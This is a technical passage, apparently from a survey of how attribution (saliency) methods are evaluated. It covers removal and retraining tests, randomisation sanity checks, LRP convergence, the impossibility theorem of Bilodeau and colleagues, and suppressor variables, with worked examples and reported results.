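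Even for a linear function, the best ranking of inputs depends on how they are removed. Setting $x_i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, and Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input therefore gives the best possible deletion score. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the input instead changes the output by $0.5 w_i$ on average, whatever the value of $x_i$. Picard and colleagues conclude that ranking by the gradient alone is then optimal. They are right that the best order in this case depends only on the weights, but their proof has the order backwards. Noise on an input with a positive weight raises the output, so perturbing the inputs with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score.

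Insertion gave more stable rankings, but worryingly, this was because an average of 80% of its score came from off-distribution images. Picard and colleagues identified these by measuring how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Insertion starts with a completely replaced image, so it favours methods that quickly bring the image close to the training data. Deletion starts with the original image, and most of its score came from images that were still fairly close to the training data.

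Ideally, a replacement would remove information without making the image strange, but Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual replacements, those that lowered the logits most also produced the strangest images. Filling the gap with realistic content can leave the important information in place. For example, if a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a generative model will replace the snow with more snow.

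Picard and colleagues instead generated a replacement image for each network that brings the inputs to its last layer close to zero. This improved the trade-off but didn't remove it. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Achtibat and colleagues did for AttnLRP, doesn't solve the problem either, because the rankings of 12 methods by this difference still changed across ten replacements.

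### Training a new network on what remains

Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when removing inputs lowers a network's performance, it is hard to tell whether the cause is lost information or the unfamiliarity of the altered input. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked inputs from every example and trains a new network on what is left. Because the new network is trained on examples with these deletions, a drop in its accuracy should reflect missing information.

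However, the new network can rely on inputs that the original ignored. In the chain from the first section, $x_2$ is almost a copy of $x_1$. Suppose the original network computes $3x_2$, the best possible prediction of $y$. A faithful method then ranks $x_2$ first, and replacing $x_2$ by its mean raises the network's expected squared error from 1 to 10.09. If one instead removes $x_2$ from the data and retrains, the error can rise to only 1.09, because the new network can use $x_1$. The retraining test therefore makes $x_2$ look almost unimportant, even though it is the only input the original network uses.

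The problem is even clearer with a network that computes $3x_1$. A faithful method ranks $x_1$ first, but removing $x_1$ and retraining lowers the error from 1.09 to 1, because the new network uses $x_2$ instead. ROAR would favour a method that wrongly ranked $x_2$ first.

Once the inputs to remove have been chosen, the error after retraining depends on how well the remaining inputs predict the target, not on the original network. This is a matter of conditional dependence in the data. The retrained network can also learn to use the positions of the removed inputs, which may reveal the class because the scores differ from image to image.

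A milder remedy, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the original network on altered inputs instead of training a new one. Basu and Chakraborty object that this shows how faithful the scores would be if the model could handle such inputs, whereas an auditor wants to know how faithful they are for the model people use. Fine-tuning also takes hours for each dataset.

### Do the scores beat random ones?

Basu and Chakraborty leave the network unchanged and compare each top-ranked set with random sets of the same size. If deletion damages the output regardless of which tokens are deleted, the damage will also appear with the random sets. Their test keeps the top 20% of the tokens and deletes the rest, so it measures sufficiency. They repeat this with 50 random sets per text and report the win rate, the share of random sets that the top-ranked set beats. Random scores should have a win rate of about 50%.

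One study tested two attribution methods, attention weights and gradients, on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, using up to 500 texts from each dataset. In 18 of the 56 combinations of method, model and dataset, the win rate was below 50%, so the scores did worse than chance. Fourteen of these 18 used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

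The 18 failures include some narrow ones, because Basu and Chakraborty judged failure by win rate, not statistical significance. Half of the 18 win rates lie between 45% and 50%. The lowest was 29.5%, for gradients in GPT-2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

The result also depended on how the other words were removed. For Llama 3.2 on the same task, attention weights won 86.4% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 42.6% when random words replaced them. For Qwen 2.5, the two figures were 77.3% and 77.5%, which is much better evidence that the top-ranked words were enough. But on long film reviews, the win rate for Llama 3.2 was higher with random words (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%), perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very unnatural text.

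Without a random comparison, a high score can mean very little. In a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty scored the reasoning steps of ten larger models instead of single words. An ERASER-style measure and the win rate led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of these only the ERASER-style measure was favourable. In one case, the raw comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was only 19%, so removing almost anything would have damaged the output.

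Removing random sets of equal size is a useful control, but the inputs that remain aren't necessarily equally unusual. For example, removing three neighbouring words can delete a whole phrase, which removing three scattered words usually doesn't do.

### Keeping the amount of information equal

Some tests for language models keep each word's vector with a probability equal to its score and set it to zero otherwise, then compare the model's next-word predictions with the original ones. This avoids having to choose a fixed number of top-ranked words. However, if a method gives high scores everywhere, the test keeps more words and so changes the predictions less.

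Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show how much the number of words kept can affect test results for decoder-only models, the usual kind of text-generating transformer. On film reviews, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and between 18 and 21 with four gradient-based methods. On a sufficiency measure where higher is better, random scores got 0.132 and the gradient-based methods got at most 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random scores, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

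Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the expected share of words kept equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, between 0 and 1, and $m$ is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45% of the words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9 and 0.3, which keep 60% and rank the words in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the curve.

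They applied the corrected test to Llama 3.1 and Mistral on five datasets. On average, random scores now came last on sufficiency for both models, as one would hope. But on comprehensiveness, random scores still matched or beat three of the eight real methods for each model.

Even on sufficiency, most methods beat random scores only when they kept more than about half the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods misrank the most important words. Equalising the number of words also leaves the altered sentences off-distribution.

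Huang and Chan also describe a version of the test that holds the attention weights at their original values, as CP-LRP does. In the ordinary version, removing a word can change where the model attends, so the measured effect includes both the lost content and the redirected attention. With attention held fixed, the effect comes mainly from the lost content. A method could therefore do well on one version and badly on the other without contradiction.

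### Optimising scores for the test

If removal tests define faithfulness, scores can be optimised for those tests directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* by training a second network to produce the scores while the original network stays unchanged. Each training step keeps the $k$ highest-ranked inputs, with $k$ chosen at random, and rewards scores that keep the output close to the original. Over many steps, this approximates optimising the whole insertion curve. Møller and colleagues report better insertion and deletion results than other methods, and good results on other measures.

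They also prove that the best ranking contains the best set of every size, provided these sets are nested. The sets are not always nested. Suppose $x_1$ adds 3 to the output by itself, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ add 10 only together. The best single input is $x_1$ and the best pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$, so no ranking can be correct for both sizes.

Zhang and McMillan optimised the insertion score directly to find out what a high score can fail to show. For each photograph, they searched for nested masks that maximised the network's output for the predicted class with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the image missing. Their maps reached insertion scores of 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50, another image classifier. The best of the eleven existing methods reached 0.487 and 0.566.

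Zhang and McMillan tested whether the masked images produced the right class in the same way as the original photographs. They looked at the channels in a late layer, each of which detects some visual feature. With the original photograph as input, they switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class's probability most, until that probability fell below half its original value. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels still off.

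Eight existing methods kept between 36% and 46% of their insertion score, while the optimised maps kept 79% in VGG16 and 82% in ResNet50. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly affected any method. The optimised maps had therefore reached the right class largely through channels that mattered less for the original photograph. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting.

In another check, they started the optimisation from an entirely black image, and convolutional networks assigned the resulting patterns to the requested class in 93% to 100% of cases. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimisation must have created the evidence.

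These maps had the worst deletion scores in the comparison, apart from one tie, so reporting deletion as well as insertion would have raised suspicion. Reporting both may not help if the scores were optimised for both, which Møller and colleagues' method allows. Zhang and McMillan did not test that method, so their results don't show that it reroutes the computation.

Their evidence is also limited to image classifiers and is weaker for the vision transformer they tested. When they removed image patches instead of channels, the optimised maps kept 45% of their insertion score, slightly less than AttnLRP's 47%. The black-image check still exposed the problem, with a rate of 99.5%. To address this, they blocked any optimisation step that would move the network's internal activations further from their original values. The strictest version scored 0.512 for VGG16 and 0.590 for ResNet50, still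 above the existing methods, and the share of the score that remained after the channels were removed fell to 36% and 42%.

### Which inputs work together

A good result on a removal test shows that the top-ranked set affects the output under the kind of removal that the test used. It doesn't show how the inputs depend on one another, even when the network is simple and the removal causes no problems. Compare

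$$x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4 \quad \text{and} \quad x_1 x_3 + x_2 x_4$$

At $(1,1,1,1)$, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline each give all four inputs the same score in both networks. Removing the inputs in the order $x_1, x_4, x_2, x_3$ gives outputs of 1, 0, 0 and 0 in both networks, and adding them in that order gives 0, 0, 1 and 2. Neither the scores nor these curves show that $x_1$ works with $x_2$ in the first network and with $x_3$ in the second. To tell the networks apart, one has to remove a specific pair. Without $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0.

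## Testing scores by randomising the network

Unlike removal tests, which change the input but not the network, randomisation tests keep the input and destroy what the network has learned. If the scores describe the trained network, this should change them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* because they found that judging heatmaps by eye can mislead.

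### Random weights and shuffled labels

One test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and recalculates the scores after each step. An edge detector, an image filter that highlights sharp transitions, often outlines the object that a network recognised. It would still fail this test because it doesn't use the network, so its result never changes.

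The other test trains a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, so the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they gave the shuffled label for over 95% of the training images, though they did no better than guessing on new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same scores as one trained on the real diagnoses, those scores can't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

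The weight test covered Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs whose weights were randomised in 17 steps, and two smaller kinds of network trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The label test used only the smaller networks. Gradients and GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and its product with GradCAM hardly changed when the weights were random. For an X-ray used to estimate a child's age from the bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map with trained and random weights.

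A software error exaggerated this result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug that had kept the maps from guided backpropagation identical when the early layers were randomised. But in their own version of the test, the maps still didn't change when the last layer was randomised. A method whose maps don't depend on the last layer can't explain why the network scored one class above another.

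### Signed scores and the shape of the input

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the test result depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues used the rank correlations of the signed scores and of their absolute values, along with two measures of visual similarity. One of the visual measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. With several blocks of Inception v3 randomised, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the absolute scores still correlated with the originals. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

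The outline comes from multiplying by the input. If 20% of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, multiplying the image by each of two unrelated sets of random gradients gives products that are zero on the same 80% of the pixels. The rank correlation of their absolute values is therefore about 0.98, while that of the signed values is about zero. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect when they multiplied images by random vectors. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients pass the weight test if one compares signed scores.

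Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, left the factor $x_i - x_i'$ out of integrated gradients. On Inception, this roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation. They also tested BERT on film reviews, where randomisation changed the scores with or without the factor, and the typical cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero. They suggest this is because word vectors lack the visible structure of images, and because positive and negative entries cancel in each word's total. The text experiments covered only about ten examples, but they are a good reason not to assume that a failure on photographs carries over to language.

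### Why some backward rules ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that several versions of LRP fail in the same way as guided backpropagation, and they traced the problem to the way these backward rules multiply non-negative numbers.

The positive-weights rule turns each layer into a matrix of shares. Column $k$ lists how neuron $k$ divides its relevance among the neurons below, so the entries are never negative and each column adds up to 1. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the input scores:

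$$R_{\text{input}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n R_{\text{output}}$$

Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix $Z$:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.56 \\ 0.28 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^6 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.668 & 0.664 \\ 0.332 & 0.336 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column gives the input scores when one unit of relevance starts at the corresponding output. The two explanations rank the inputs in opposite orders after one layer but are almost the same after six. Each extra layer replaces the two columns with weighted averages of them, which brings them closer together even if the layers differ.

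In the limit, all columns are multiples of one vector $c$, and the product has rank one. It can be written as $C = c\gamma^T$, so for any starting vector $v$,

$$Cv = c \, (\gamma^T v)$$

The number in brackets can change the size and sign of the scores, but $c$ always determines their proportions. Sixt and colleagues prove that products of non-negative matrices approach this form, under conditions that exclude, for example, matrices with orthogonal columns. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones, because each neuron passes relevance only to a small region.

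Convergence isn't always a mistake. If all the weights in a network are positive, its outputs may themselves become almost the same function of the inputs. The trouble is that the rule produces non-negative shares even when many weights are negative. Consider this network:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(3x_1 - 2x_2)$$

$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(2h_1 - h_2), \qquad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(3h_1 - 2h_2)$$

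Near $(1, 1)$ all four neurons are active, and the formulas simplify to $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$. The matrices of shares for the two layers together are

$$\text{basic rule: } \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{positive weights: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

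The basic rule correctly assigns each output to its own input. The positive-weights rule assigns both outputs to $x_1$, although $y_2$ doesn't respond to small changes in $x_1$.

To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for most of the modified rules on the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for other methods.

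### Which rules the result covers

The theorem applies to the positive-weights rule and to the deep Taylor decomposition, which uses that rule after every ReLU. It doesn't apply to the basic rule, which equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. Because the gamma rule's shares can be negative, the theorem applies to it only in the limit of large $\gamma$.

Allowing some negative relevance doesn't always prevent convergence. The alpha-beta rule still converged in the experiments with its usual setting, which gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of 1. Weights of 5 and 4 reduced the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps rather noisy. A common combination, which uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional ones, responded to randomisation on VGG-16. But the later layers could only strengthen or weaken whole regions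 of the map, and couldn't change which details stood out within them. The combination didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50.

DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that passed the test. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them mix, so negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive in the layer below. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the other rules.

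All of these experiments used image classifiers. Sixt and colleagues expect the positive-weights rule to converge in recurrent networks too, because a recurrent network unrolled over time is a deep feed-forward network. They didn't measure how quickly the rule converges in an LSTM. The 2017 LSTM rule gives gates no relevance and uses the basic rule everywhere else, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

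### When faithful scores should barely change

Sometimes the trained and the random network should get similar scores. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network may respond to it. A faithful map would then highlight the digit for both networks.

They therefore designed tasks in which training should change which parts of an image a network uses. In one, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. The maps for a random network highlighted both photographs, while those for a network trained on the task highlighted only the first. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this test.

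Yona and Greenfeld conclude that these tests give no reason to prefer the gradient. However, their trained and random networks differed in every layer, so the early layers alone could have changed the maps. Sixt and colleagues' finding concerns the later layers, and the two results are compatible.

The order of randomisation matters for a similar reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023) that randomising from the top leaves much of the computation in place. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful score for that pixel is zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

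Strong activations also tend to stay influential after randomisation. Suppose two groups of neurons of the same size feed into a neuron with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that, if the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of only about 3%. In networks with residual connections, part of the signal bypasses the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of the classifier ResNet-34, the logits remained correlated with their original values.

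### Noise gets a perfect score

The similarity measures have a flaw of their own. For two patches $A$ and $B$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, SSIM is

$$\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1}{\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and so, nearly, is the SSIM. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore pass with an almost perfect score. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration illustrates this: the average similarity between a gradient map and random noise was within 0.002 of zero on all four of their measures. Since gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, the test favours them.

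Binder and colleagues also found that the test's ranking of methods conflicts with the ranking from removal tests. On three image classifiers, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when blurred patches replaced the highest-scoring regions. They conclude that randomisation can show whether the weights affect the scores, but can't rank methods.

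The conflict doesn't show that the methods that failed are sound. In a photograph with one main object, a map that outlines the object can do well in a removal test even if it doesn't depend on the network's last layers. Noise also can't explain why the positive-weights rule gives nearly identical maps for different classes, because that comparison leaves the network intact and noise would make the maps less similar.

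### Two repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the weight test in two ways. The smooth version reduces noise by averaging the scores over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, while guided backpropagation and the positive-weights rule barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore inflated the gap, but about nine tenths of it remained.

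The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts the scores into bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. The result is the relative increase in entropy from the original scores $e$ to the scores $\hat{e}$ of the random network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

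A faithful method should give a positive $q$, on the assumption that a random network's scores contain less information and so look more disordered. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best.

This avoids rewarding scores that are noisy from the start, but a histogram doesn't show which input has which score. If randomisation swapped the scores of "keys" and "cabinet", $q$ would be zero even though the explanation had changed.

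### Passing with the wrong scores

A failed test is informative only if the test compares signed scores, accounts for noise, and uses a task and a form of randomisation that should change what the network relies on. The comparison between classes comes closest to meeting these conditions, and the positive-weights rule fails that test.

Passing the weight test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Suppose a programming error shifts every gradient score one word to the right, so that "to" gets the score of "keys". The shifted scores change with the weights exactly as much as the correct ones, so they pass the test whenever the correct ones do.

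## What a score implies about the model and about the data

A correctly calculated score can still lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose an attribution method gives yesterday's rainfall a high score in a network that forecasts river flow. The score alone doesn't show that a slightly different rainfall figure would have changed the forecast, which is a claim about the network, or that rainfall is associated with river flow, which is a claim about the data.

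### Equal scores, different behaviour

The problem with the claim about the network appears even when the network has only one input, $x$. If $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0, any complete method must give $x$ a score of $f(1) - f(0)$, because there is no other input to which it could assign part of the difference.

| Network | Score of $x$ at 1 | Output when $x$ rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Rises by 0.1 |
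| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 1 | Stays the same |
| $\min(3x, 2 - x)$ | 1 | Falls by 0.1 |
| $\min(x, 5x - 2)$ | 3 | Rises by 0.1 |

The first three networks have the same score but respond to a small increase in three different ways. The first and last respond identically near $x = 1$, yet one score is three times the other. Each score correctly measures how much the output differs between 0 and 1, but not how the output changes close to 1.

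Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, extend this to networks with any number of inputs. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness here means that the scores add up to

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where $X$ comes from the baseline distribution, which can be a single point or a whole training set. Linearity concerns networks whose inputs don't interact, so that $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. In such a network, a linear method gives $x_j$ the score it would get if $f_j$ were the entire network. Integrated gradients satisfy both conditions, and so does SHAP in its usual version, which treats the inputs as independent. Bilodeau and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for the original version of SHAP, based on conditional expectations.

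The user's task is to choose between two descriptions of the network. As $x_j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value and the other inputs stay fixed, does the output stay constant, for example, or does it rise? The user sees the scores and nothing else. Call the probability of correctly answering "constant" the specificity and the probability of correctly answering "rises" the sensitivity, each for the network where the user does worst. The theorem states that

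$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "constant" achieves 1 + 0. No rule based on the scores can achieve a sum above 1, and the same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours.

To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues build networks whose inputs don't interact. By linearity, the score of $x_j$ then depends only on $f_j$, and by completeness it equals $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. They let $f_j$ follow the first description within $\delta$ of the actual value and extend it as a straight line outside that range, choosing the slope so that averaging over the baseline gives whatever score they want. They repeat this for the second description with the same target score.

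This gives two networks that have the same scores but behave differently near the input. If a rule outputs "rises" with probability $p$ given these scores, it is right with probability $p$ for one network and $1 - p$ for the other.

### How far the theorem reaches

The construction requires a class of networks flexible enough to contain these functions, such as sufficiently large ReLU networks. It also requires baseline values outside the range of interest, since otherwise there is nothing to adjust. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where the slope is constant and equals the score divided by the input's distance from the baseline.

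"No better than guessing" therefore describes the worst case over a large class of networks. It doesn't imply that scores mislead users half the time on the networks that training produces. Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP give $x_j$ a score of exactly zero if the network's output doesn't depend on it, so a nonzero score still proves functional dependence, though not necessarily near the actual input.

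A zero score proves much less. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's overall hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that this inference isn't generally valid.

Occlusion isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't formally cover it. But when inputs don't interact, occlusion gives the same scores as integrated gradients with the same baseline, so the same kind of counterexample applies to it.

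The plain gradient does better on this task, since it is the slope at the input and correctly shows whether the output responds to a small enough change. How small the change must be depends on the network. Bilodeau and colleagues' formal statement uses one size of change for all networks, but their proof chooses the size after fixing the network. The difference matters because a network can be flat at the input and steep a tiny distance away, so the gradient alone doesn't show over what distance it is reliable.

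### Trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that errors can be common in simple models. One example is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline distribution that has mean 0 and variance 0.75. If $a = 1$, any complete method gives a score of −0.75, although the slope is +1. If $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution, the score and the slope have opposite signs about 31% of the time.

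In a test on real data, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tested how well the scores predicted whether raising an input gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

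Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. On some of the tables, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs at random points near the input. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, though each input was a single pixel.

The test of direction predicted that raising an input would raise the output if the input's score was above a threshold. But the sign of a complete score also depends on which side of the baseline the input lies. For $f = 3x$ at $x = -1$ with a baseline of 0, the score is −3, even though raising $x$ raises the output. Some of the failures may therefore come from misreading the sign. Integrated gradients did generally do better when the baseline was each input's minimum, which puts all inputs on the same side. Misreading the sign can't explain the poor results on sensitivity,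 because that test ignored the sign.

### Running the network again

One can find out what happens when an input changes by changing it and running the network. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works when there is a limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its input.

Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of $x_j$, and we want to know whether raising $x_j$ by up to 1 ever changes the output by 0.1 or more. If it does, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch of $x_j$ at least 0.1 long. A query that raises $x_j$ by a random amount between 0 and 1 has at least a 10% chance of landing in that stretch, so 22 independent queries have over a 90% chance of finding a difference. If the output is constant, no query will find one.

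The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% probability when the inputs vary by 5%. They present this as a brute-force solution that future methods should improve on. More broadly, they advise stating exactly what one wants to know before choosing a method.

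### A useful input that is unrelated to the target

Conclusions about the data can fail even when we know everything about the network. Suppose the target $z$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a sensor measures it with noise $\eta$. A second sensor measures only the noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $z$ exactly, even though $x_2$ is independent of $z$. $x_2$ is a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the target that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

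Suppose the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4. In an example with $z = -1$ and $\eta = 3$, the inputs are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, and the output is −1. In the table, methods that need a baseline use zero, which is the mean of both inputs.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP rule, integrated gradients | 2 | −3 |
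| SHAP, inputs treated as independent | 2 | −3 |
| SHAP, conditional expectations | −0.27 | −0.73 |
| Covariance of the input with the output | 1 | 0 |

With conditional expectations, SHAP takes the correlation between the inputs into account, but the problem remains. Given only $x_1 = 2$, the expected value of $z$ is 0.46. Adding $x_2 = 3$ lowers it to −1, and half of that change counts toward $x_2$'s score.

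Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the scores for a more general case, in which the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical. If the correlation is $c$ and the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the weights of the best model satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c \, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

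If the correlation is 0.8 and $x_1$ has three times as much noise as $x_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative input. Keeping only the top-ranked inputs would therefore not filter out the suppressor.

Wilming and colleagues found that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor a nonzero score. Their printed formula for integrated gradients is wrong for a linear model, but the correct one, weight times distance from the baseline, leads to the same conclusion. The usual forms of LRP and deep Taylor decomposition also give the suppressor a nonzero score, as do permutation importance, which measures how much predictions worsen when one shuffles an input, and counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the decision.

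The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all use the correlations in the data. One is the covariance in the last row of the table, which Wilming and colleagues call the pattern approach. Another averages the output over all examples that share a value of $x_2$ and checks whether this average varies with $x_2$. A variant of deep Taylor decomposition also gives the suppressor zero if one estimates its reference point from the data.

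Removal tests don't expose the problem. Setting $x_2$ to zero in the example above leaves $z + \eta$ and raises the expected squared error from 0 to 4, so a method that gives $x_2$ a high score looks faithful.

### Is the suppressor's score wrong?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that such scores can't serve the purposes people use them for. Their statistical association property requires that an input get a nonzero score only if it has a marginal statistical association with the target. They consider this property necessary for checking models, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to intervene on.

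A nonzero score for $x_2$ describes the model correctly, because the output $x_1 - x_2$ changes whenever $x_2$ changes and $x_1$ doesn't. A score of zero would not show this functional dependence. The score also reflects a statistical dependence, since $x_2$ helps to predict $z$ once $x_1$ is known. It is misleading only when read as evidence that $x_2$ by itself is associated with $z$, or that $x_2$ causes $z$.

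Haufe and colleagues' examples show how easy it is to make that mistake. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a network may use age to correct the reading, and a doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common among older people. In hiring, a network may give weight to an applicant's sex either to favour one sex or to remove the effect of sex from another input, and the score is the same in both cases.

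Interventions can be misleading too. If the noise in our example rose by 1, both inputs would rise by 1 and the output would stay the same. Changing $x_2$ would affect the output only if someone edited it in the network's input and left $x_1$ alone, and this edit would have no effect on $z$.

However, requiring a marginal association goes too far as a general rule. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let

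$$y = x_1 x_2$$

As with the two coins in the first section, neither input is associated with $y$ by itself, but together they determine it. The pattern approach assigns a score of zero to both inputs, while the Shapley value of each input at $(1, 1)$ is 0.5.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make this argument with a product of inputs that are 0 or 1. The argument fails for those inputs, because $y$ averages 0.5 when $x_1$ is 1 and is always 0 when $x_1$ is 0. It holds when the inputs are −1 or 1.

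The example is a problem for the statistical association property. Haufe and colleagues say the property should help researchers discover unknown interactions, such as those between genes. But if two genes mattered only in combination, as in this product, a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero.

### Setting the other inputs instead of observing them

Martin and Haufe look for a measure that gives suppressors zero but still detects interactions. They illustrate the problem with a blood test for diabetes in which the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose depends on both the disease and the carbohydrates in the meal:

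$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \cdot \text{carbohydrates} + 40 \cdot \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

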